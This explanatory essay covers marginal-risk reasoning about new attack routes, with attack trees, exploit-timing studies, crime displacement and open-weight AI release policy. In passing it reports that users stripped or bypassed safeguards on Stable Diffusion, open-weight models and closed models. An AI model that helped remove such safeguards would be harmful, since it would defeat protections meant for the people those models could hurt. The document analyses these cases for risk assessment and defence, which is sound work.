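# Judging a new attack route by the risk it adds to cheaper existing ones

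## What does it mean to judge a new attack by the risk it adds?

The marginal risk of something new is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. The idea matters most when one person demonstrates a new way of causing damage and another replies that easier ways already exist. For example, a locksmith might show that anyone with the right tools can pick a house's front lock in ten minutes. A neighbour might reply that no burglar will bother with the lock because the owner leaves a ground-floor window open.

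The locksmith and the neighbour can both be right. The lock is worse than the owner thought, but the owner may be no worse off for it. People make arguments like the neighbour's in computer security, in biosecurity and in disputes over which AI models companies should release. Such an argument sometimes settles the matter, but it can also rest on a guess about attackers that nobody has checked, and readers can't tell which from the argument alone.

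### Terms

A *route* is a way of bringing about a given harm, which security writers also call an "attack vector". The window and the lock are two routes to the same burglary. Every route has a cost to the attacker in money, skill, time and the danger of being caught. These costs vary between attackers, so the *cheapest route* depends on who is attacking. An open window is little use to a burglar who cannot climb, and the same cyberattack has very different costs for a teenager and an intelligence service.

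Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Absolute risk* is the total expected harm, whatever its source. Suppose that with the window open the house has a 5% chance of a burglary each year, and that a burglar takes £4,000 worth of goods. The absolute risk is £200 a year. If the neighbour is right, the locksmith's demonstration leaves it at £200. If the demonstration tempts a few more people to try, and the chance rises to 6%, the absolute risk becomes £240 and the marginal risk is £40. As a formula:

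marginal risk = expected harm with the new route − expected harm in the baseline

A marginal risk of zero doesn't mean the house is safe, because the owner still stands to lose £200 a year. The neighbour has shown only that the lock is the wrong thing to worry about.

The *baseline* is the state of the world from which the comparison starts. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines that AI developers could use, including the technology of some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can considerably change the estimate of added risk, but developers do not consistently specify which one they used, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

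Comparisons of this sort are older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison can still be meaningful when both underlying figures are uncertain. The approach does need a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, largely from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimates how much the models add. No such baseline exists for the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because that harm cannot occur without AI.

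Three more terms are specific to AI. *Uplift* is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance at a task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only internet search. Uplift is one component of marginal risk but should not be used as a substitute for it, because a person can get better at a task without ever doing harm. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse or steal, such as training it to refuse certain requests; company policies also use the term "mitigation". An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Its users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or take the model back.

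### The critic's argument

Written out as premises, the neighbour's reply looks like this:

1. Attackers want the harm and do not care about the method.
2. A cheaper route to the same harm is already open.
3. Attackers know of the cheaper route and are able to use it.
4. So they will take the cheaper route whether or not the new one exists.
5. So the new route changes nothing, and its marginal risk is zero.

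The argument is good within limits. If the first three premises are true of every attacker who matters, the fourth line follows once we also assume that attackers prefer cheaper routes. The argument is also a useful corrective for audiences who see a demonstration that an attack is possible, because they can easily conclude that the attack is likely, or that the world became more dangerous on the day of the demonstration.

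The step from line 4 to line 5 is weaker than it looks. An attacker might keep using the window and add the new route, which could increase the harm. "Changes nothing" also applies only while the window is open, and the owner may shut it next week.

### Three decisions

People reach for this argument in at least three different decisions, and it pushes them in different directions.

A researcher deciding whether to publish a weakness must weigh how much publication would add to what attackers can already do against how much it would teach defenders. If attackers would gain nothing because they already have an easier route, the researcher may as well publish.

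Somebody with a budget must decide whether to spend it on a defence. The owner with money for only one repair should fix the window first. Large AI companies apply a version of this test when they decide which dangers deserve special rules. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which describes the Forum's practice, lists "heightened marginal risk" as the first of four features that such dangers share. A model that is only about as effective as existing tools, such as search engines, lacks that feature. The other three features are severity, a credible path to extreme harm, and the potential for sudden or irreversible damage.

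Finally, a developer must decide whether to release a technology, and the critic's argument is now close to written policy in this area. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and with proprietary models, and counts the added risk as minimal if the model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. It recommends simplified evaluation for a model well below the frontier, and the most intensive testing and an outside audit for one that exceeds the best closed models. The document is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial stake in how strict the test is. The document also describes Z.AI's own conduct. In August 2026, the company cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners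 test GLM-5.3 first. It then broadened access, and released the weights last, once the safety evaluations were complete.

A finding that a new attack adds no risk is therefore a reason for a researcher to publish the method, for an owner not to buy a better lock, and for a developer to release a model's weights. If the finding is wrong, some of these decisions are harder to reverse than others. The owner can still buy the lock, though perhaps too late, but nobody can unpublish a method or recall weights from the computers that hold copies.

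### A framework from the dispute over open weights

The dispute over open-weight models led to a method for checking the argument case by case. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) trace that dispute to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and then released it in stages over nine months, largely because it feared mass disinformation. In August 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights. Users soon bypassed its filters and spread AI-made pornography, some of it resembling real people. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it.

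One side of the debate over open language models warned of scams, disinformation and bioweapons, and the other defended open research and competition. They often agreed on the facts. An open model could supply accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but so could the internet. Whether that was alarming depended on how much the model added to the risk already posed by the internet, and few people had spelled out that comparison.

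Kapoor and colleagues adapted the framework's six steps from threat modelling in computer security. They applied it to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. One was Hazell's 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is fraud by emails that appear to be written personally for the recipient. The steps for this example are as follows.

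1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the way it would happen, and the attackers and their resources. Hazell did this clearly: low-skilled fraudsters plan the campaign and leave the writing of the emails to a language model.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* How much spear phishing is there without open models, and how much damage does it do? Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader account of their cost to society.
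3. *Describe the existing defences.* Email services and operating systems already filter out suspicious messages. Hazell discussed some defences briefly, with little on how well the built-in ones work.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Given the answers to the second and third steps, what do open models add? For phishing the telling evidence would be that they help fraudsters get past the filters. The study had no analysis of this.
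5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* Defences can improve after a new risk appears, sometimes with the help of the same technology. Hazell considered AI-based defences and the governance of models, but not how robust present defences are or whether anyone needs further ones.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* A worry about machine-written phishing may assume, for instance, that the existing filters will fail. It may also overlook that writing such emails was already cheap. Hazell did not examine assumptions of this kind.

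The neighbour's argument is mostly about steps 2 and 4. The steps on defences add that an attack usually has several stages and a new tool may make only one of them cheaper, which the house example hides. A filter, for instance, treats a fraudulent email much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about a study of disinformation. Language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but this does little for the attacker because spreading it, which involves maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs much more.

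The fourth step also applies to closed models, which are a safer baseline than open release only if their safeguards work. Users have found ways around those safeguards too.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete by this standard. The exception was a study of child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but on its own it does not show that open models increase the risk to society. The gaps in these six studies also don't show that the added risk is small, so a critic can't cite them as proof of safety.

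Their own worked cases reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding at it with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used pre-existing techniques to make more than 100,000 such images of women by 2020. But users could adapt an open model to produce images of a specific person, and once someone shared the adapted model, people with no expertise could run it on a laptop. "You could already do this" was true, but premise 2 still failed because the old route had not been cheaper for most of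 the people involved.

These verdicts date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model. The low rating for vulnerability discovery rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, so the analysis would need to be redone before applying the rating to the models of 2026. Z.AI's decision to give security partners access to GLM-5.3 before anyone else suggests that much has changed since then. The complaint about method is less dated, as Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with baselines, although the source they cite for this is from January 2025.

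Kapoor and colleagues also note two limits of their framework. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it can't settle a release decision by itself because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of holding a model back.

### What the argument takes for granted

Williams and colleagues examined the critic's reasoning in one narrow case, where a company wants to relax its safeguards because an equally capable rival model has weaker ones. They argue that misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the third condition unlikely to hold and the first two questionable. For example, an attacker may use the famous model when an obscure one would have served better. They add that their list of conditions is not exhaustive.

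For attacks in general, a critic who wants to dismiss a new route needs most or all of the following to be true:

- The open route is cheaper for every attacker who matters, including the unusual ones.
- Attackers really do choose by cost, and their response when a route closes is predictable enough to plan around.
- The new route gives no extra help to somebody who combines it with an old one.
- No defence depends on the new route staying shut as one of several layers.
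- The cheap route will stay open at least as long as it would take to build a defence against the dearer one.
- Somebody has measured what attackers could do in the baseline, and the baseline is the right one for the decision at hand.

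## How does the added risk depend on the routes already open?

The neighbour compared one window with one lock, but most targets have many more routes, and a single route can take several steps. To work out how much risk a new route adds, you need a list of the existing routes and a rough idea of what each takes to carry out. Security engineers often draw this list as an *attack tree*.

### Attack trees

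An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out underneath. Schneier (1999) used a safe as an example in *Attack Trees*. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. Some of these branch again. For example, the thief might learn the combination by finding it written down or by bribing somebody who knows it.

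An attacker needs only one branch of an OR node, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch. An AND node requires every branch, so its cost is their sum. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud. If the listening costs £5,000 and the coaxing costs £15,000, the route costs £20,000. The analyst prices each of the lowest branches and works upwards to find the cost of the cheapest route at the top of the tree.

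Schneier advises analysts to redo the calculation when somebody discovers a new vulnerability and see how the figure at the top changes. If it stays the same, the critic has a good case. Schneier made that case about PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's hard drive, and either was much easier than breaking the shorter key. Schneier compared the longer key to an enormous stake in the ground that the enemy is supposed to run into, when a low fence all the way round would protect better.

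For the same reason, making one route more expensive helps a defender only up to the cost of the next cheapest route. In one version of the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. The employer then raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would have to be $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats for that amount.

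Schneier stated these rules informally. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), worked out when they are valid. They treat a tree as shorthand for a list of complete attacks, each made up of basic steps. Two analysts can draw trees of different shapes that stand for the same list, and the answer shouldn't depend on whose drawing we use. For the cost of the cheapest attack it doesn't, because addition distributes over the minimum:

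x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The total is the same whether an analyst adds the cost of a shared step before or after picking the cheaper of two alternatives.

The rule for combining steps depends on the quantity being measured. For the skill an attack requires, Mauw and Oostdijk use the maximum at an AND node, since somebody who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest. The cheapest route may therefore not be the one that takes the least skill.

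### Counting the attackers who can pay

A price is not yet a risk, because we also need to know how many people can pay it. Let N(c) be the number of attackers who can afford a route that costs c. This number can only fall or stay the same as c goes up. When a new route appears, then,

attackers added = N(lower of the old and new cheapest cost) − N(old cheapest cost)

If the new route costs more than the cheapest existing one, the two terms are equal and the added risk is zero, as the critic argues.

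In this example, which uses invented numbers, three routes lead to the same harm. Two are old: route A costs £1,000, which 100 attackers can afford, and route C costs £50,000, which only 4 can afford. A researcher then demonstrates route B, which costs £20,000 and which 10 attackers can afford. Everybody who can afford B can also afford A, so B adds no attackers. If a defender had already closed A, the cheapest old route would be C, and B would raise the number of attackers from 4 to 10.

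The table shows what a defender gains by closing routes once all three exist.

| Routes still open | Cheapest route | Attackers who can pay | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A, £1,000 | 100 | none |
| A and C | A, £1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| B and C | B, £20,000 | 10 | 90 |
| C only | C, £50,000 | 4 | 96 |

To turn these counts into expected harm, suppose that each attacker who can afford some route has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, and that an attack would do £1 million of damage. Each attacker then adds £10,000 a year to the expected harm. When A is open, the absolute risk is £1 million a year and the marginal risk of B is zero. Closing A raises the marginal risk of B to £60,000 a year.

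Even while A is open, B makes a future repair of A less valuable. Before the researcher found B, closing A would have stopped 96 attackers, and now it would stop only 90. The critic is still right that the discovery put nobody in more danger on the day it was made.

The formula also covers tools that make an existing route cheaper. Suppose B is the eavesdropping route, and a new gadget cuts its £15,000 step to £500, so B now costs £5,500. Nobody has a reason to use B while A costs £1,000, so the gadget adds no attackers. With A closed, B would add everybody who can pay £5,500 but not £50,000, which is at least the same 6 attackers and probably more.

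### When an attack can fail

So far an attacker who can pay always succeeds. Real attacks often fail, and a target may face many people who each try something different. A second model suits that case better. Each route i has a probability p_i of succeeding within the year, whatever happens on the other routes, and the harm occurs if at least one of them succeeds. Route j then adds

p_j × the product of (1 − p_i) over all the other routes

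The product is the chance that every other route fails. Only in that case does it matter whether route j works.

Suppose a burglar can get through the lock with probability 0.3 and through the window next to it with probability 0.9. The lock then adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the chance of a burglary. If the owner repairs the window so that the burglar gets through it with probability only 0.1, the lock adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is nine times as much, even though the lock itself hasn't changed.

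In this model a worse route still adds some risk unless another route is certain to succeed, but in the attacker count it adds none. An example in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) shows why. One attack takes a single step and succeeds with probability 0.07. The alternative needs two steps, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01, so it succeeds with probability 0.0095. The paper calculates the probability of the most likely attack, which is 0.07 with or without the two-step alternative. If attackers tried both independently, the chance of success would be about 0.079, so the two-step attack would add roughly 0.009.

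Both figures are valid. The likeliest-attack figure fits one attacker who has one attempt and picks the best option, and the higher figure fits a target that faces attempts by every available method. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), the literature contains several incompatible definitions of what a tree means and how to calculate its metrics. A critic who says a tree shows no added risk should therefore specify which calculation produced the zero.

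Reliability engineers have used the same mathematics since the late 1960s to decide which part of a machine matters most. *Birnbaum's importance measure* is the rate at which a system's reliability changes with the reliability of one part. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives two other ways to calculate it. The first is the system's reliability when the part certainly works minus its reliability when the part has certainly failed. The second is the probability that the part is critical, meaning that the other parts are in a state where the system works if this part works and fails if it fails.

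For attacks, the defence on each route is a part, and the harm is a failure of the system. The house stays safe only if the lock and the window both hold. The importance of the lock is the chance that the window holds, which is 0.1 when the window route works with probability 0.9. Multiplying this by 0.3, the chance that the lock fails, gives the 0.03 from before. Rausand calls this product the improvement potential, because it is how much a perfect lock would raise the chance that the house stays safe.

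A part's importance depends on how the system is put together and on the reliability of the other parts, not on its own reliability. A locksmith can demonstrate more convincingly that a lock can be defeated, which raises the estimate of how easily the lock fails, but we still wouldn't know whether the burglar could have got in through the window anyway.

Rausand also shows that, when a system needs all its parts to work, the least reliable part has the highest importance. Here the window has an importance of 0.7 and the lock 0.1. Lowering the burglar's chance of getting through the window by one percentage point therefore reduces the overall chance of a break-in seven times as much as doing the same for the lock, so the neighbour was right to suggest starting with the window.

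The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the routes are independent. Rausand warns that the measure, defined as a rate of change, is not usable when parts can fail from a common cause, and attack routes often share causes. A skilled burglar is good at both locks and windows, and a careless owner neglects both. If everybody who can beat the lock can also get through the window, the lock route adds nothing instead of 0.03. If the lock gives way in every case where the window holds, it adds 0.1. Beside the repaired window, which works with probability 0.1, the lock route adds between 0.2 and 0.3 however the two are related. The assumption therefore matters most when an old route is already very likely to succeed, which is the situation critics like to point to.

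### Why routes need judging in sets

Suppose that, in the example of routes A, B and C, A has a twin that also costs £1,000. Closing only one of the two stops nobody, because all 100 attackers can use the other. Closing both stops 90 people. A critic who judged the routes one at a time could dismiss A because of the twin, then the twin because of A. Each dismissal would be correct on its own, but together they would leave the two worst routes open.

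The same problem arises in a milder form when the attempts are independent. If a burglar tries both routes, with a 0.3 chance of getting past the lock and a 0.9 chance of getting through the window, the chance of a burglary is 0.93. Making the window perfectly secure would reduce that by 0.63, and making the lock perfectly secure would reduce it by 0.03. Those reductions add up to 0.66, but securing both reduces the chance by 0.93.

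Nuclear engineers ran into this difficulty when US regulators considered sorting power plant equipment by importance to decide which categories needed special treatment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, pointed out that analysts usually calculate importance for one item at a time, but a decision may affect a whole group, which can be significant even if each item in it is not.

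One remedy is to calculate a figure for the pair. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) includes a formula of this kind for two components of a machine. It starts with the result when both are present, subtracts the result for each one alone, and adds back the result with neither. For routes A and B, with C always open, the number of attackers is 100 with both, 100 with only A, 10 with only B, and 4 with neither:

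100 − 100 − 10 + 4 = −6

The negative sign means the routes are substitutes, so each adds less risk when the other is open. For A and its twin, with B and C open, the figure is −90. A positive figure would mean the routes are complements, which happens when an attack needs two steps and neither is useful alone.

Philosophers and computer scientists have met a similar problem in assigning blame. In the simplest version of an example from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame*, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and either stone would have broken it. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw or without Billy's, so neither would be responsible under a test that removes one throw at a time. Chockler and Halpern instead count the other changes needed to make Suzy's throw decisive. Only one is needed, that Billy doesn't throw, so her degree of responsibility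 is 1/2. With three causes that are each sufficient, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

By this measure A and its twin would score 1/2 each, which is more sensible than zero. But the score only counts changes and ignores how likely they are. In the original example without the twin, B would also score 1/2 for the six attackers who can afford it but not C, because closing A would make B decisive for them. B would get that score whether A is due to close next week or will stay open permanently.

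Ranking the routes and closing them in order can also fail, because one ranking may not suit every budget. Suppose that 100 attackers can use either of two routes, Q and R, and that 10 others can use only a third route, P. A defender with money for one repair should close P, which stops 10 people, since closing Q or R alone stops nobody. With money for two repairs, the defender should instead close Q and R, which stops 100, and leave P open.

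It is safer to compare whole sets of defences. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) describes how to do this by finding, for each defence budget, the highest price the defender can force on the attacker. Say closing A costs £5,000 and closing B costs £3,000. A defender with £3,000 can close B, but the cheapest attack still costs £1,000, so the money is wasted. With £5,000 the defender can close A and raise the price to £20,000. With £8,000 the defender can close both and raise it to £50,000. Spending £3,000 on B is therefore quite good value, but only once A is closed.

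Comparing sets also reveals defences that close several routes at once. Mauw and Oostdijk describe a building that an intruder can enter by stealing the key, forcing the lock or picking it, and then opening the door. Suppose each of the first three steps costs £3,000 to prevent and barring the door costs £4,000. An analyst who goes route by route will choose the £3,000 defence each time, for a total of £9,000, but barring the door blocks all three routes for £4,000. Mauw and Oostdijk use the cost of defending against every attack as their example of a quantity that the simple bottom-up method can't handle. Adding up the cheapest defence for each attack can give a different total from the one calculated on the tree.

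### What the calculations take for granted

The attacker count rests on four assumptions, and B can turn out to matter when any of them is false.

It treats all the routes as leading to the same harm. Suppose A does £1 million of damage and B does £5 million. The 10 attackers who can afford B may now prefer it, even though A is open and far cheaper. If they all do, and each still has a 1% chance of attacking each year, B adds £400,000 a year to the expected harm without adding any attackers. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) accounts for this by assigning each attack both a cost and a damage value, then finding the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. N(c) also counts each attacker only once, although someone with £20,000 could use route A twenty times.

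The count also assumes that the analyst and the attackers know every route. Schneier admits that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack, and suggests asking other people to add to the tree, over several months if necessary. If the analyst forgets a cheap route, B seems to add more risk than it does. If attackers don't know about an existing route, B adds more risk than the count suggests. For example, if three of the six people who can afford B but not C have never heard of A, publishing B adds three attackers even though A is open.

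The price list is also the same for everyone, although costs differ between attackers. In Schneier's example, bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. An accurate count would go person by person, and B would add everyone who can use B but couldn't use any older route. If A is cheap but difficult and B is expensive but easy, B might add some people who are rich and unskilled.

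Finally, the attackers in the example have no difficulty switching routes. When A closes, the 90 who can't afford another route drop out, and the other 10 move to B or C straight away. Evidence is needed to tell whether real attackers behave like this. If half of those 10 gave up instead, closing A would stop 95 people.

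## Do attackers keep to the cheapest route, and what do they do when it closes?

The critic's argument holds only if attackers prefer the cheap route, and the attacker count also assumed that they switch as soon as it closes. Researchers can check both claims where attacks are common enough to count. The most detailed evidence comes from software, where the route is often a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Attackers need code, called an *exploit*, to take advantage of the flaw.

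### Why an attacker might ignore a new flaw

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) proposes that mass attackers, who want to infect as many computers as possible and don't much mind whose, avoid unnecessary work. Security standards often assume instead that attackers will sooner or later use every serious flaw they can. A mass attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit, and then very little to keep it running. The attacker earns money from computers that have the flaw, and earns less as owners install patches, the updates that remove it. One study cited in the paper found that patching 90% of vulnerable systems may take more than six months.

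Suppose an attacker has an exploit that works on 100,000 computers, and somebody publishes a second flaw in the same version of the same program. An exploit for the second flaw would cost £20,000 and work on the same computers, so the attacker has little reason to build it until patches have stopped the first exploit from working on many of them. It might be worth spending £20,000 now to exploit a flaw in a different program on another 100,000 computers.

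Allodi and colleagues turned this into a formula for the best time to introduce a new exploit:

T* = (1/δ) × log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × N × Δθ ]

C is the cost of developing the exploit, r is the revenue per infected computer, and N is the number of target computers. Δθ is the extra share of those computers that the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula applies when the bracket is at least 1. The attacker waits longer if development costs more, and less time if revenue or the number of new victims is higher. For a second flaw in the same version, Δθ is zero, so nothing offsets the development cost. An attacker who might use any exploit at any time is the special case in which exploits cost nothing to develop.

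This reasoning predicts that mass attackers will have only one reliable exploit per software version and will favour flaws that are easy to exploit. They should wait a long time, probably more than 100 days, before replacing an old exploit with a new one. The wait should be longer when the old exploit can still reach many victims, and shorter when the new one works on different computers. Attackers should also need fewer victims to recover the cost of exploiting a flaw that gives fuller control of each computer.

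### Two million records

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers, whose owners had agreed to share the data. The researchers followed each computer for up to three years. Outsiders cannot see when an attacker decides to write an exploit, so they looked at the delay between pairs of successive attacks. They dropped 112 of the 1,573 attack signatures, the patterns Symantec's software uses to recognise attacks, because those 112 could have matched more than one flaw. The final dataset had about 2.3 million observations.

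A pair of attacks could use the same flaw twice, a new flaw in a different version of the program, or a new flaw in the same version. The model predicted that the first kind would be the most common and the last the rarest. Repeated use of the same flaw dominated in every category of software. The rest of the ordering held for browser plug-ins, but the results for servers were mixed. Office and other productivity software saw no attacks on a second flaw, which fits the model but may only mean that attackers had little interest in such software.

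Internet Explorer seemed to break the rule, because attacks on a second flaw in the same version were more common than attacks on a different version. One pair of flaws in version 7 accounted for the entire reversal. The published exploit code for one was essentially the other's code, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit had taken almost no work to develop. The exception therefore supports the idea that the work of developing new exploits holds attackers back.

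A regression gave weaker support. With controls for the victim's location, changes to the computer and how often it was attacked, all the coefficients had the predicted signs. Each extra year between two attacks was associated with about 9% fewer affected computers, and an easily exploited second flaw with about 37% fewer. Allodi and colleagues interpret the second result as showing that attackers need fewer victims to make a cheap exploit worthwhile. But the model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and the effect of time had the wrong sign in the simplest version without the controls.

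*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) examines more directly how long an exploit lasts. It uses Symantec records from July 2009 to July 2012 on 120 flaws to test whether a second attack on the same computer uses the same flaw as the first or a new one, depending on the delay between them. The same flaw was more likely until the delay reached about 800 days. After 1,000 days, it still accounted for about 20% of the repeat attacks.

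These results support the critic, with one change to the argument. Mass attackers kept using what they had already paid for, which may not be the cheapest route for someone starting from nothing. Because the development cost of an old exploit is already spent, attackers may stick with it even if a new one would have been the better choice at the start.

Work aversion may not be the whole explanation. Allodi and colleagues consider whether only a few people can write good exploits and those people are busy. They think the competitive underground market in exploits makes this unlikely, but they can't rule it out with their data. Suppliers of the other parts of an attack might also be hard to find, which would slow everybody down. The explanation matters because a shortage of skilled people could end quickly if a tool replaced the skill.

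### The picture in 2026

Those records are more than a decade old, and finding flaws has since become much easier. By mid-November 2026, the organisations that number software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

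Attackers evidently still ignore nearly all flaws. Someone who finds one more, and knows nothing else about it, should expect that nobody will ever see an attacker use it. But the steady share of flaws that attackers exploit counts against the work-averse model. If attackers needed only one good exploit per program, the extra flaws should have left the number exploited roughly unchanged, and the share should have dropped. Instead, the share held steady while the total number of flaws doubled, so the number exploited also doubled.

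I would not lean hard on that ratio, though.

The total is inflated because GitHub and VulnCheck both added old flaws to their records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue the identifying numbers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count that avoids this division. Google's threat researchers found 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

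Google's researchers attribute the increase to the rapid use of flaws that were already public. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version and work out what was fixed than to search for unknown flaws. In the 2021 formula, this means C has fallen for one kind of exploit. Attackers who choose by cost should then use more such exploits, so the increase is stronger evidence against the prediction of slow replacement than against the premise that cost matters.

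Attackers have also become faster. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports even shorter delays. Of 332 exploited flaws that the company tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026, attackers tried 36% within a day of publication and another 27% within the week. The two firms track different sets of flaws, and both figures exclude the great majority, which nobody exploits.

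The recent figures are compatible with an exploit that lasts 800 days because they record the first attempt to use a flaw, whereas the 800 days is how long new flaws took to overtake the old one in repeat attacks. An attacker can try a new flaw on the day it is published and keep using an old one for years. In the first week of September 2026, the sensors behind Zero Day Clock still recorded attempts on flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Old exploits keep working because many owners never finish patching. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports this figure from Verizon for flaws that attackers were already known to use.

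One case from November 2026 fits the model badly. More than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, became public that month, and VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of those flaws receiving official numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, six of them new. A work-averse attacker would have needed only one exploit per version. However, several attackers were involved, and each may have built only one or two exploits. If the exploits took almost no work to build, the case would also resemble the Internet Explorer exception. The decoys still recorded no attacks on more than 90 of the flaws.

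### What happens after a closure

In software, a route closes gradually as owners install the patch. The 2015 study measured the time between the first exploit attempt and an attack on a different flaw. The median was 454 days for browser plug-ins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for servers. Allodi and Massacci had expected this order, because administrators maintain servers carefully and people at the time seldom updated their plug-ins. If that explanation is right, attackers replace a route as it closes, and they do so sooner when it closes faster. But Allodi and Massacci had no data on how often people updated each kind of software, and the difference between servers and Internet Explorer was significant only at the 10% level.

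The delay helps defenders even if the attackers eventually return. Allodi and Massacci also suggest lengthening it by having different owners defend against different subsets of the remaining flaws once everyone has patched the one in use. No single new exploit would then work on most computers, so the attacker would pay the same fixed cost to reach fewer victims.

Terrorism is a harder test because the attackers are fewer and more committed. In January 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effects of this policy and five others using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model was a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type. They added terms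 that switch on at the date of each policy. Because the model covered several types of attack, it could detect a rise in other types as well as a fall in hijackings.

Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, went up. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings similarly fell and assassinations rose. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack were complements, which tended to rise and fall together. Comparing attacks before and after a policy began is a crude way to measure its effect, because other things change at about the same time. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba signed an agreement on the treatment of hijackers, which may also have reduced hijackings. Still, the result is a strong reason not to count only the attacks that a defence was built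 to stop.

Criminologists call this movement *displacement*, and they have looked for it after many ordinary crime-prevention projects, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations containing 574 observations of whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, where crime also fell in places or at times that the project did not cover. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the new protection ends. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the crime prevented.

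The 26% is the share of observations that showed some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. Evaluators can also miss displacement, because counting burglaries in the next street is fairly easy, but noticing that a burglar has taken up fraud is much harder. A switch to a different type of crime matters more for a dispute about routes than a move to the next street.

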